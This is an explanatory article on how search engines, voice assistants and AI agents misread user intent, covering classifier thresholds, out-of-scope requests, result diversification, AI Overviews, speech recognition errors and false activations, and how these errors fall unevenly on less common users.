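# Intent classification errors in search, voice assistants and AI agents, and who bears their cost

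## What an intent classifier does and the ways it goes wrong

Intent classification is the task of working out, from the words of a request, what the user wants done, which is called the intent. Search engines, voice assistants, customer-service chatbots and AI agents all do some version of this before anything else. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, give the example of "what's my balance?", which a banking system should map to looking up an account balance. "How much have I got left?" expresses the same intent in other words. The same words can also express several intents.

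The front-end is the part of a system that receives a request and decides what happens next, and the operator is the company that runs it. An intent classifier within the front-end assigns each request to one of several possible intents. In the classic design, developers fix the list of intents in advance. *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (2024) formally defines the classifier as a function I(u) = c that takes an utterance u and returns one class c out of N predefined classes.

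A system can seldom act on an intent alone. A request to move money also needs an amount and two accounts, and these details are called slots. According to *Recent Neural Methods on Slot Filling and Intent Classification* (2020), a typical model assigns one intent label to the whole utterance and one slot label to each word, and estimates the joint probability of these labels given the words. Researchers once used separate models for the two tasks, and Weld, Huang and colleagues (2021) trace how joint models overtook them in *A survey of joint intent detection and slot-filling models*.

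Large language models have changed how intent classification is done more than they have changed the task itself. In function calling, a model receives a list of functions and writes a call to one of them, such as a function that sends a text message, with the recipient and message body as arguments. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (Rezagholizadeh and Samiee, 2026) describes this as the replacement for the older pipelines. The function's name replaces the intent, and its arguments replace the slots. When several tools, agents or models share one front-end, a component called a router sends the request to one of them, and its choice is again a guess about intent.

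### From two words to a decision

Suppose a user types "cancel Thursday" to an assistant that has access to a calendar, a grocery account and an alarm clock. The user doesn't say what to cancel, so the classifier has at least three candidate intents: cancel a meeting, cancel a grocery delivery, or switch off an alarm. "Thursday" fills the date slot in each, but doesn't specify which Thursday. The meeting intent also requires a slot for the particular meeting, which the request leaves empty.

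The classifier next gives each candidate a confidence, its estimate of the probability that the candidate is correct. A later section covers calibration, which is whether, for example, guesses with a confidence of 0.75 are right three times in four. The operator sets a threshold, the confidence above which the system acts without asking. Google Cloud's *Intent matching*, part of the manual for the chatbot builder Dialogflow, lists three outcomes. If the best candidate reaches the threshold, the system returns it as a match. If no candidate does, the system uses a fallback intent, typically a reply that it did not understand. If the developer has not defined a fallback, the system matches nothing.

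The scores depend on more than the words. Dialogflow favours intents that fit the conversation's current context and uses priorities set by the developer to break near-ties. If someone has just been looking at the calendar, it is therefore more likely to interpret "cancel Thursday" as a request to cancel a meeting. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about the query "hotels in London", which may come from a future tourist comparing areas at a desk or from someone with a smart watch standing in heavy rain in central London.

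A threshold by itself handles ambiguity badly, because more than one intent can clear it. *Build more effective conversations on Amazon Lex with confidence scores*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, illustrates the problem with a banking bot. Lex, the division's chatbot service, has a default threshold of 0.4. If one intent scores 0.95 and the next 0.65, the first is probably right. If they score 0.75 and 0.72, a bot that picked the higher score would be relying on a margin of 0.03. Each pair adds up to more than one, so a developer cannot treat the scores as shares of a single probability. The sample code therefore also checks whether the second score is within a set distance of the first. If it is, the code looks up which accounts the customer holds. A customer with only a checking account gets that balance at once. A customer with two accounts gets a clarifying question, in which the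 bot asks before acting whether they mean the credit card or the checking account.

The same procedure would work for "cancel Thursday". If the user has no grocery order due that day and no alarm set, the meeting is the only thing to cancel, and asking would waste the user's time. If there is both a meeting and a delivery, the assistant should probably ask, although it also has to weigh the harm of a wrong action against the annoyance of a question.

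AWS has since moved some of this work to a language model. Operators can have the model handle every request or only those where the older classifier's confidence falls below the threshold, according to AWS's *Improve intent classification and slot resolution in Lex V2 with assisted NLU*. With another feature, the model judges whether a request is ambiguous and, if so, asks the user to choose from two to five possible intents. AWS's *IntentDisambiguationSettings* lists this feature as off by default, so users see these questions only if the operator has turned it on.

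### What changes when the front-end acts

When a search engine misjudges a query, the user can see that the results are wrong and type something else. An AI agent acts on its guess by sending a message, placing an order or deleting a file, and the user may learn of the guess only through its consequences. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) warns that agents which directly execute an under-specified request may take irreversible actions.

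Repair means noticing and undoing a misreading, and noticing can be the harder part. Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, point out that an agent's failures can spread through side effects before anyone observes them. They read 170 failed agent runs and marked the first step in each from which the agent did not recover. In one group of runs, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 115 retail tasks, such as returning an item or changing an address, and failed at 39. Of those failures, 13 came from missing information about what the user wanted, 6 from a misread goal, and 2 from a request for something the agent had no tool to do, so intent problems of some kind lay behind just over half.

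That proportion does not hold for agents in general, and GPT-4o is an old model by now. Among 42 failed runs of a system that diagnoses cloud-service incidents, only 8 fell into these categories, all of them cases of missing information. A plausible reason for the difference is that retail customers say what they want bit by bit in conversation, while the incident system follows a written troubleshooting guide.

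### The kinds of error

A misreading occurs when the system acts on an intent or slot the user did not mean. The table shows each kind of error using the same two words.

| Kind of error | What happens with "cancel Thursday" |
|---|---|
| Wrong intent | The user meant the meeting, and the assistant cancels the grocery delivery. |
| Right intent, wrong slot | The assistant cancels next Thursday's meeting instead of this Thursday's. |
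| Out-of-scope request forced into a known intent | The user meant a dental appointment, which the assistant has no means of cancelling, and it cancels a meeting. |
| Speech not meant for the system | The user says the words to a colleague, and a smart speaker nearby acts on them. |
| Silent assumption | The user has three meetings that day, and the assistant cancels the earliest and replies "Done". |

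Extra training can make a model choose the wrong intent more often. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee tested a small phone model given extra training on about seven functions. On a test of fifteen functions, most of them new to it, the model named the right function for 35% of requests, compared with 49% for the same model without the extra training. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee suspect that the specialised model had come to assign high confidence to the calls it had been trained on, such as opening the Wi-Fi settings, and produced those instead of the correct unfamiliar one.

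Their work also shows why slot errors need careful counting. After training on the fifteen functions, their own model chose the right function every time, but its arguments matched the answer key in only 76.5% of cases. Most of the mismatches were optional settings that the model had left out and the phone would have filled in correctly. When the researchers rescored the results by what the phone would actually do, accuracy rose to 100%. The same rescoring raised a second model's accuracy on Google's older set of functions only from 82.3% to 82.6%, although that model chose the right function 95% of the time. In roughly one request in eight, it chose the right function but at least one argument was still marked wrong, in a few cases perhaps only because the model had reworded a place name.

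An out-of-scope request is one that fits none of the intents the system knows. These requests are bound to occur because few users know exactly what a system can do. For *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019), Larson, Mahendran and colleagues collected 22,500 requests covering 150 intents and another 1,200 that fit none of them, including "create a contact labeled mom". They cared most about the share of out-of-scope requests a classifier caught, because a false match gives the user a completely wrong response, while an unnecessary fallback reply only prompts the user to try again. The best classifier sorted in-scope requests with at least 96% accuracy under most conditions, but no system caught more than 66% of the out-of-scope requests.

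Rodrigues and Vas repeated the exercise on the same collection with newer tools. RoBERTa, a text classifier that they trained on the collection, caught 58.1% of out-of-scope requests, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model given only a list of the intents, caught 85.6%. But on ordinary requests, the language model was right 89.2% of the time, compared with 96.0% for the trained classifier. Rodrigues and Vas also trained a classifier on 75 of the intents and then gave it requests belonging to the other 75, as if a company had moved it to a new app. It scored 0% because it could only output labels from its own list, so it assigned every request an intent the user did not have.

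The formal definition of intent classification begins with a user's utterance and assumes it was addressed to the system, so it doesn't fit overheard speech well. A classifier given the overheard words "cancel Thursday" can score them as highly as if they were a command, so an earlier component has to filter them out.

Unlike the other errors, a silent assumption may be a correct guess. The system's fault is that it chooses between possible meanings without telling the user, who then has no cue to check. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, calls this the "Silent Failure". In its example, an agent told to "clean up" data takes this to mean deleting every row with a missing value, and writes the code. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel plan that assumes the traveller has a car. A user who relies on public transport might discover this only after booking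 a room.

The harm a silent assumption does depends on what the user left out. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from research questions and gave the shortened versions to agents that search the literature and write reports. When a question about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation no longer mentioned tonsils, the report drifted to bleeding in the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a skin disease did not change the score, because the report covered severe cases anyway. On the vaguest versions of one question set, GPT-5.4 with search tools showed no sign of detecting the gap in 74.3% of runs. On two other question sets, an average of 71% of the documents GPT-5.4 cited supported its claims when the questions were complete, and 69% did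 when they were vaguest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Checking the sources would therefore have given a reader little sign that the vaguer question had led the report off course. Wen and colleagues note that someone without expertise may find the mismatch only after reading a long report, and must then work out what went wrong and ask again.

### What average accuracy hides

Operators and researchers usually summarize a classifier with one number, the share of requests it gets right. That number depends on who makes the requests. Suppose 900 of 1,000 requests come from group A and 100 from group B, and the system misreads 5% of group A's requests and 20% of group B's.

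| | Requests | Error rate | Errors | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 5% | 45 | 69% |
| Group B | 100 | 20% | 20 | 31% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 6.5% | 65 | 100% |

Overall accuracy is 93.5%, but group B makes 10% of the requests and gets 31% of the errors. A request from group B is four times as likely to be misclassified as a request from anyone else.

The average also gives an operator little reason to fix the gap. Lowering group A's error rate from 5% to 4% removes 9 errors and raises accuracy to 94.4%. Halving group B's error rate removes 10 errors and raises accuracy to 94.5%. The two improvements look almost identical on a dashboard, and the first may well be easier because group A supplies nine times as much training data. Thresholds can also favor the larger group. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best overall score on a sample of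 requests. This is a reasonable method, but the resulting threshold will suit whatever kind of request makes up most of the sample.

Real test results show the effect for rare intents, though not directly for groups of people. In ATIS, a long-standing collection of air-travel requests, about 71% of the test requests have the intent "flight", so a program that always answered "flight" would be about 71% accurate. Rodrigues and Vas found that RoBERTa reached 95.9% accuracy on ATIS but a macro-F1 of only 63.1 out of 100. Macro-F1 scores each intent on both missed requests and false matches, then averages those scores, giving every intent equal weight. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable, since four of the 26 intents never occur in the training data. Even so, a much simpler classifier based on word counts had a higher macro-F1, 68.0, with slightly lower accuracy, 95.2%. An operator choosing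 between the two on accuracy alone would have picked RoBERTa, which handled the rarer requests worse.

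## How search engines guess what a query means

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of how to find documents that answer a request, long assumed that people search because they want information. In *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), Broder argued that people searching the web often want something else, and divided queries into three classes by intent. Users enter informational queries, such as "normocytic anemia", to find facts they expect to be on some page. They enter navigational queries, such as "Greyhound Bus", to reach a particular site, and transactional queries to find a place to do something, such as shop or download a file.

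The classes matter because they call for different results. A navigational query usually has one right answer. For "haaretz", the name of an Israeli newspaper, a list of Israeli newspapers is a much worse result than the paper's own site. A broad informational query like "cars" has no single right answer. With transactional queries, users care about prices and speed of service, but this information was usually unavailable to general search engines.

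Broder estimated how common each class was in two ways. In 2001, 3,190 users of the AltaVista search engine answered a pop-up survey about what they were trying to do. From their answers, Broder estimated that 24.5% of queries were navigational, about 36% transactional and about 39% informational. He also inspected 400 queries from AltaVista's log and classed 20% as navigational, 30% as transactional and 48% as informational. Some of the difference may come from who chose to answer the survey, since only about one user in ten did. But with the log, Broder had only the words of each query to go on, and he classed a query as informational if it fitted neither of the other classes. He called inferring intent from a query "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess".

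Requests to AI search systems are longer and more varied. In *Search Arena* (2025), a collection of prompts that people gave to language models with web search, only 19.3% of the prompts were factual lookups. These averaged 17.2 words, while the other prompts averaged 66.7. Longer prompts give a system more evidence of what the user wants, but they can contain several intents. The researchers needed secondary labels for prompts that were ambiguous or had more than one purpose.

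### Clicks and reformulated queries as labels

A classifier learns intent from queries labelled with what the user meant. Operators can't pay people to label every query, but users' behavior provides labels for free. If most people who type "haaretz" click on the newspaper's home page, the query is probably navigational. Broder dates the use of click data to a second generation of search engines that began in 1998 and 1999. A user's next query can also serve as a label, as when someone searches for "flash", clicks on nothing and then searches for "flash gordon".

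Labels based on clicks reflect what most users mean. Suppose 1,000 people type the same query. 600 have one meaning in mind, 300 have a second and 100 have a third. If the engine labels the query with the meaning that gets the most clicks, the label is wrong for 400 people. More data won't help, because the next 1,000 people will divide in the same way.

The engine could record the proportions instead, but these depend on which results it already shows. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that more than 97% of clicks fall on the first page of results. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users want the third meaning, but it appears only on the second page and just 5 of them get that far. It then receives 5 of 905 clicks, and the engine estimates that 0.6% of users want it instead of 10%.

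Reformulated queries correct some of this, because people who rephrase often didn't find what they wanted in the first results. But users who give up leave neither a click nor a second query. A click is also weak evidence of satisfaction. A later section returns to this problem through an audit of whether Bing satisfied different groups of users equally well.

### Covering several meanings on one page

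A search engine that shows a list doesn't have to settle on one meaning. Result diversification is the practice of choosing results that together cover several. Some early methods compared documents with each other and favored those that were relevant but unlike the ones already chosen. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, worked from the meanings themselves. Their example is "Flash", which could refer to Adobe's media player, the adventure hero Flash Gordon or a village in Britain. They choose the set of results S that maximizes the probability that a user who types the query q finds at least one of them useful:

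P(S|q) = Σ_c P(c|q) × (1 − Π_{d∈S} (1 − V(d|q,c)))

Here P(c|q) is the share of users who have meaning c in mind, and V(d|q,c) is the probability that result d satisfies a user with that meaning. The product over all results d in S is the probability that every result fails such a user, so one minus the product is the probability that at least one succeeds. The sum weights each meaning by its share of users. The formula assumes that users look at every result on the page and that, for a given meaning, whether one result fails doesn't affect the chance that another does.

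In the earlier example, 60% of users mean A, 30% mean B and 10% mean C. Suppose at first that any result about the meaning a user has in mind satisfies that user. A single answer about A then serves 60% of users, while a page with one result for each meaning serves everyone but requires some scanning. If the results appear in the order A, B, C, users read an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 results to reach the one they want.

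Real results are less reliable, so suppose instead that each satisfies 80% of the users who mean its subject. Agrawal and colleagues' algorithm, IA-Select, fills the page one position at a time, always picking the result most likely to satisfy a user whom none of the earlier results satisfied.

| Position | Meaning of the result chosen | Users it newly serves | Users served so far |
|---|---|---|---|
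| 1 | A | 60% × 0.8 = 48% | 48% |
| 2 | B | 30% × 0.8 = 24% | 72% |
| 3 | A | 12% × 0.8 = 9.6% | 81.6% |
| 4 | C | 10% × 0.8 = 8% | 89.6% |

After the first result, users who mean A and are still unsatisfied make up only 12% of the total, so B comes next. The third position goes to a second result about A, because 9.6% is more than 8%. A page with room for three results would therefore leave out meaning C. Agrawal and colleagues accept this because they aim to serve the average user, not to represent every meaning.

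On a page of ten results, IA-Select serves people with less common meanings better than a proportional split would. A proportional split gives A six places, B three and C one, which leaves 20% of the people who mean C without a useful result. IA-Select gives them four, three and three, which reduces that figure to less than 1%. But it needs good estimates of how common each meaning is. If it used the click shares from the earlier example, where C's share had shrunk to 0.6%, the first result about C would drop from fourth place to seventh.

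When each document has only one meaning, IA-Select finds the best possible page of results. When documents can have several, it is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value. Agrawal and colleagues used it to reorder the top 50 results from a commercial search engine for about 900 queries, and it scored higher than three commercial engines. They had used the same estimates of intent to build the pages and to score them, so they also ran a test in which paid workers chose the meaning of each of 200 queries from three options. Workers disagreed on the meaning of more than 70% of the queries, though the researchers had picked queries that their classifier had labeled ambiguous. The score for the first five results rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.869, though Agrawal and colleagues say that an improvement of 0.01 is considered difficult in this field.

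### When one answer replaces the list

Google now often places an AI Overview, a short answer written by a language model, above its ranked results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) notes that before this change, Google chose which sources to show, but users chose which to read and trust. According to *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026), classical methods for diversifying search results assumed a human would read the ranked list. When a system generates an answer, a language model reads the list instead, and the user reads the model's answer.

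Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. When ChatGPT searched the web, it received an average of 43 web addresses per prompt and cited 13.3% of them in its answers. A page about the user's intended meaning could be among the addresses the user never sees. If the answer covers only meaning A, the 40% of users who meant something else have to notice this and search again.

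How often users get a generated answer depends on what they ask. Grossman and colleagues submitted 11,500 queries to Google in December 2025. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of a representative sample of real users' queries, and informational queries were the most likely to produce one. The rate was 17.4% for shopping keywords and 94.6% for complex questions from a Reddit forum. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found overviews for 97.0% of the English queries in a different set.

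Ranked results still appear below an AI Overview, and their sources are largely different. Grossman and colleagues found that, on average, only 18% of all the sources returned by either one appeared in both. A user who scrolls down may therefore find a meaning that the overview left out, but a chatbot that gives only a written answer provides no ranked results to check.

Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, compared Google's ranked results with five AI search systems on 4,706 queries. They used a language model to identify the main concepts that came up for each query, then measured what share of them each system mentioned. Over all queries, the ranked results and the AI systems covered about the same share. The tenth of queries where the systems agreed least tended to be incomplete or ambiguous, such as "what is an example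 of inequality?". On these, the ranked results covered a median of 67% of the concepts, AI Overviews 55%, and GPT-4o with an optional search tool 48%. These figures are for systems from September 2025, and they measure breadth, not how many users found what they wanted.

The same researchers asked each system for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. AI Overviews made one mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of Georgia. The researchers meant the country, but since they were searching from the United States, the state was a reasonable guess. AI Overviews could still have named both Atlanta and Tbilisi in one sentence, whereas a page of ranked results can show both without being designed to.

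A list of results also shows disagreement that a single answer can hide. Kirsten and colleagues looked at questions that could be answered yes, no or with a mixture, and found that all ten top results agreed for only 16% of them, but the AI systems gave a plain yes or no 74% of the time. Even with randomness set as low as each system allowed, the systems changed their answers to between 9% and 27% of the questions when asked again five minutes later.

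Small changes in wording affect generated answers more than ranked lists. Grossman and colleagues made 200 edits that kept the intent the same, such as changing "what is" to "what's". They scored how closely the sources matched before and after each edit, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical rankings. Repeating an unchanged query gave 0.69 for AI Overviews and 0.86 for the ranked results, and the edits lowered these to 0.49 and 0.74. They suggest that the small model behind AI Overviews may rely more on keywords than on intent. Switching between a phone and a desktop computer also lowered both scores, to 0.53 and 0.79. Different results may be justified in this case, because the device can be evidence of what someone wants, as in Zamani and colleagues' example of a search for London hotels.

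### Splitting a question into several searches

AI search systems often replace the user's query with several of their own, a technique called query fan-out. AI Mode, Google's conversational search service, breaks a question into subtopics and searches for each of them, for example when a user asks how sleep tracking differs between a smart ring, a smartwatch and a tracking mat (Google, 2025). Google also uses fan-out in some AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode*.

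Fan-out could serve the same purpose as diversification if the system searched for each possible meaning of a query, but searches for subtopics may all concern the same meaning. A system that takes "flash" to mean Adobe's player could run ten searches about its versions, security and replacements without finding anything about Flash Gordon.

In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, the average number of searches per prompt ranged from 1.8 for Claude to 4.6 for Grok. Claude ran its searches one after another, while the others also ran several at once. The researchers could trace about 80% of the terms in the first searches to the earlier conversation, which can help clarify an ambiguous prompt. Over successive rounds, the searches named more specific dates, places, people and things.

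Amani and colleagues see this narrowing as a way to reduce ambiguity. That is right if the added details match what the user meant, but their measure of specificity doesn't test whether they do. If the first search adds the wrong place or product, later searches may rely on the same unstated assumption.

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a small study of brand visibility, suggests that fan-out can also change the type of intent. It examined 80 prompts from real ChatGPT users. Fan-out occurred for 18 of the 23 commercial prompts but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. Both of those informational prompts led to a commercial search, but two cases are far too few to show how often this happens.

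Retrieving more results may not help a system correct an answer it has already given. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested search agents, which are language models that can search and read pages over several steps. They placed a model's own earlier wrong answer in the conversation and let it search. With 20 results per search instead of 5, the agents found 8.6 percentage points more of the documents containing the answer, but their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. In another test, the researchers gave models passages containing the correct answer. A confidently worded wrong answer earlier in the conversation still lowered one model's accuracy by 16.1 points. Both tests involved factual errors rather than misread queries, so they are only indirect evidence about ambiguous queries.

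### Keeping the alternatives in view

A generated answer can still present several meanings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) proposes that a model list each interpretation of a request together with its answer. For one ambiguous history question, a version that gave only answers produced "Greater Moravia", "The early Polish state" and "The Holy Roman Empire", which left the reader to work out what question each one answered. *MARCH* (2025), a test built from ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer, applies a similar idea. It rewrites each question into at least two clearer ones and combines their answers into one longer answer. In the 60/30/10 example, three labelled sentences would serve everyone with a little extra reading, much as the ranked page did.

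This works only when the possible meanings are few and the system recognizes them. In *InteractComp*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when searching cannot settle which meaning is right. Each of their 210 questions had a little-known answer, but described only what that answer had in common with a similar, more popular one. The agent could search, answer, or ask yes-or-no questions of a simulated user who knew the missing details. The best of 17 models, GPT-5, answered 13.7% of the questions correctly. When the researchers supplied the missing details at the start, the best score was 71.5%, so most of the difficulty was in finding out what the user meant.

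Deng and colleagues attribute the failures to overconfidence, since the models could have asked for clarification but seldom did. All 17 models are now old, and the questions were deliberately hard, so the 13.7% figure is a poor guide to how often agents misread ordinary searches. The test does isolate users who want the less popular of two things that fit the same words, a group that click-derived labels also serve badly.

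An agent has less room to hedge when it acts on a request than when it answers one. It can describe three possible meanings in a paragraph, but it can't sensibly buy three different tickets in the hope that one is right. If it buys the ticket that 60% of users would want, the other 40% have to request a refund, when they could have found the right ticket by scanning a results page for a moment.

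## How voice assistants turn speech into a command

A search engine receives the exact words a user types, but a voice assistant has to guess the words from sound before it can guess the intent. It also has to guess whether anyone was talking to it. The classic design divides this work among separate components that run one after another. *Learning to Rank Intents in Voice Assistants* (2020) describes four, which transcribe the speech, interpret the transcript, decide what to do, and speak the reply. Many assistants also start with a wake-word detector, which listens for a phrase such as "Hey Google".

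### One request, step by step

Suppose a user says the wake word and then "Cancel Thursday's call with Marta." The wake-word detector was already running, discarding any sound that didn't match the wake word. *AnovaX* (2026), an experimental assistant that runs mostly on the user's own computer, applies a simple rule while asleep, ignoring every phrase that doesn't contain "anova" together with a word such as "hey" or "hello".

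The speech recognizer then turns the audio into text. In this case it makes one mistake and outputs "cancel Thursday's call with Martha". A further step may tidy the text, for example by changing "seven" to "7".

Next, the intent classifier labels the transcript as a request to cancel a call and fills the slots with Thursday and Martha. Its confidence may be high because nothing in the text looks wrong, but that confidence doesn't account for whether the transcript matches the speech. Suppose the recognizer gets names like this right 70% of the time, and the classifier interprets a correct transcript correctly 98% of the time. The chance that both are right is 0.70 × 0.98, or about 69%, even though the classifier's confidence score is 98%.

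The recognizer can limit the damage by passing on more than its best guess. *End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2022) reviews several ways to do this. The recognizer can supply a list of its most likely transcripts, a confidence score for each word, or a word confusion network, which is a compact map of the alternative words at each point and their scores. In principle, the assistant can then add up the evidence over all the transcripts:

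P(i|a) = Σ_w P(i|w) × P(w|a)

Here, a is the audio, w is a possible transcript, and i is an interpretation, meaning an intent with its slots filled. The formula assumes that only the words matter, not how the user said them.

Suppose the recognizer gives "Martha" 55% and "Marta" 45%. The next component, which ranks the candidate interpretations, can use evidence besides the sound. *Learning to Rank Intents in Voice Assistants* proposes keeping language understanding separate from information about the assistant's current state, and scoring how well the two fit together. If the calendar shows a Thursday call with Marta and none with Martha, Marta should rank first. If it shows both calls, a ten-point lead is a weak reason to cancel either, and the assistant should probably ask which one the user meant.

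An assistant that keeps only the best transcript has no such second chance. If there is a call with Martha, the assistant cancels it. A reply of "Done" doesn't reveal the mistake. "I've cancelled your call with Martha" does, but the names differ by one consonant, so a user who is half listening may miss it.

### What the word error rate leaves out

Engineers usually judge a recognizer by its word error rate, which is (S + D + I) / N. S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words the speaker said. *Towards end-to-end spoken language understanding* (2018) points out that developers train the recognizer separately from the classifier, and train it to minimize a measure that typically gives every word equal weight. But some words matter much more than others for identifying the intent and slots.

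Suppose 100 requests are ten words long and each contains a name. A recognizer that gets 30 of the names wrong and everything else right has an error rate of only 3% (30 of 1,000 words), but 30 of the 100 requests now refer to the wrong person. Another recognizer that drops the word "please" 30 times has the same error rate and causes no wrong actions.

Names cause a large share of transcription errors. *OSynth* (2026), a study of meeting transcription, found that names, numbers and technical terms accounted for about two thirds of the differences between one system's transcripts and the correct text. In one meeting, the system assigned a task to someone whose name it had made up. It identified the right person only after the researchers added a step that recognized participants by their voices. A list of the workplace's jargon also helped the system recover the terms "BLE" and "ARCBUS",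 but added context helped less with numbers.

Recognizers can be just as likely to mishear the words that carry the intent. *With One Voice* (2021) compared two recognizers for a voice assistant in Booking.com's travel app. On recorded conversations, the first had the lower word error rate, 25.3% against 29.0%. On commands to the app, its error rate was higher, 45.2% against 38.7%, and it got "booking" wrong in 198 of 415 uses, compared with 31 for the second. An operator who relied on the conversation results would have chosen the recognizer that got the app's most important word wrong almost half the time. Current recognizers have far lower error rates, but a test can still favor the wrong one when its speech differs from what users say to the product.

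In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) streamed English dictation to eleven current speech recognizers and found that systems with similar error rates on easy recordings can differ widely on harder ones. On speech recorded in a quiet room, Zoom's recognizer had an error rate of 7.4% and one of OpenAI's had 7.3%. When the speaker whispered, Zoom's error rate rose to 34.7%, mostly because it left out 28% of the words, while OpenAI's rose only to 8.8%. A single speaker read all of these messages, but in a separate test on recordings of 107 people, Zoom's was among four systems that lost between 7% and 31% of whispered words, while six others lost under 2%.

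Words can also be lost before the audio reaches the recognizer. Many voice apps use a voice activity detector, a small model that detects whether a stretch of audio contains speech. If speech is discarded at this stage, later components can't recover it. When Mansoor and colleagues placed a detector in front of OpenAI's Whisper model and discarded the audio it classified as silence, the error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%.

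### Models that process audio directly

Many voice agents no longer have a separate intent classifier. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two common designs. A cascade turns speech into text, has a language model decide what to do and say, and turns the model's answer into speech. A speech-to-speech system uses one model that takes in and produces audio, though other software may still run its tools.

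The speech-to-speech design does not rely entirely on a transcript. According to *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), converting speech to text loses its rhythm and intonation, and information about who was talking over whom. "Cancel Thursday" with a rising tone may be a question about whether Thursday is off. The transcript may contain the same two words for the question and the command, but a model that processes the sound can take the tone into account.

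Mistakes are harder to trace in a model that goes straight from audio to an action, because it may leave no transcript. If a cascade cancels the wrong call, its operator can read the transcript and see whether the recognizer wrote "Martha". Some designs keep a partial record. Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time, produces a stream of text alongside its speech, which Xu and colleagues say gives some visibility but does not expose every step that leads to an action.

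Better transcription does not guarantee better understanding. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) compared pipelines with end-to-end models on finding and labelling names in speech. The pipelines typically transcribed the speech more accurately, even when they scored lower on the task. The task score penalizes a system for labelling something as a name when it isn't one, which a count of correctly transcribed names doesn't measure.

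Both designs face a timing problem. To reply quickly, newer systems start to interpret a request before the speaker has finished it. If the user says "Cancel Thursday's call, no, sorry, Friday's", an agent that acts at the first pause will cancel the wrong call. Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request ready to execute. They argue that designers should keep the decision to commit separate from the detection of silence. A pause suggests that someone has stopped talking, but it is weak evidence that the system has enough information to act.

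### Was the speech meant for the assistant?

A voice assistant can transcribe speech perfectly and still misinterpret it if the speech wasn't addressed to the assistant. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) opens with an example in which someone is watching television and a line of dialogue happens to sound like the wake word. The recognizer produces a clean, complete sentence, and the assistant responds to it. This error is called a false activation, and it can't be detected from the transcript alone.

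The wake-word detector checks only whether the audio contained a certain phrase. *AnovaX* states that its rule keeps background chatter from triggering an action. That protection fails if the recognizer mistakes similar sounds for the phrase or if someone on television says it. Whether the user wanted the assistant to respond is a separate decision about intent, and the assistant can get it wrong by acting on speech that wasn't meant for it or by ignoring speech that was.

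Saraswat and colleagues at Samsung measured both errors on 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, of which human reviewers had labelled 1,309 as unintentional. A language model used the sound, the transcript and the state of the device to estimate how likely each activation was to be accidental. The threshold works in reverse here, because the assistant ignores the speech only if the estimate is high enough, so raising the threshold lets more accidental speech through.

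The researchers also tested an added layer that learns from users' reactions. If a user says "stop" or doesn't respond to the assistant, the layer treats the activation as probably accidental. If the user repeats a command that the assistant ignored, the layer treats the command as probably real. It stores general patterns from these cases, such as the type of background noise, and supplies them to the model the next time.

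| System and threshold | Clear requests ignored | Difficult requests ignored | Accidental activations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 0.85 | 6.0% | 21.0% | 44.7% |
| With feedback, 0.85 | 2.0% | 6.8% | 56.8% |
| Model alone, 0.90 | 3.0% | 10.9% | 74.6% |
| With feedback, 0.90 | 2.0% | 6.5% | 59.3% |

Difficult requests are those with at least one problem, such as background noise, unclear pronunciation or a cut-off recording. At the lower threshold, the model alone ignored them three and a half times as often as clear ones. The burden of a strict filter therefore falls mainly on people in noisy homes and cars, and people whose pronunciation the system handles badly. The feedback layer reduced both errors at 0.90, but at 0.85 it ignored fewer real requests and accepted more accidental speech. These results include some of the interactions the layer had learned from, so they probably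 overstate its performance. Even in these results, the assistant would have responded to more than half of the accidental activations.

### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

A false activation can send a recording of a private conversation to the assistant's operator. Apple and Google were sued over such recordings in the summer of 2019 and settled before trial, Apple for $95 million and Google for $68 million. Both companies denied wrongdoing.

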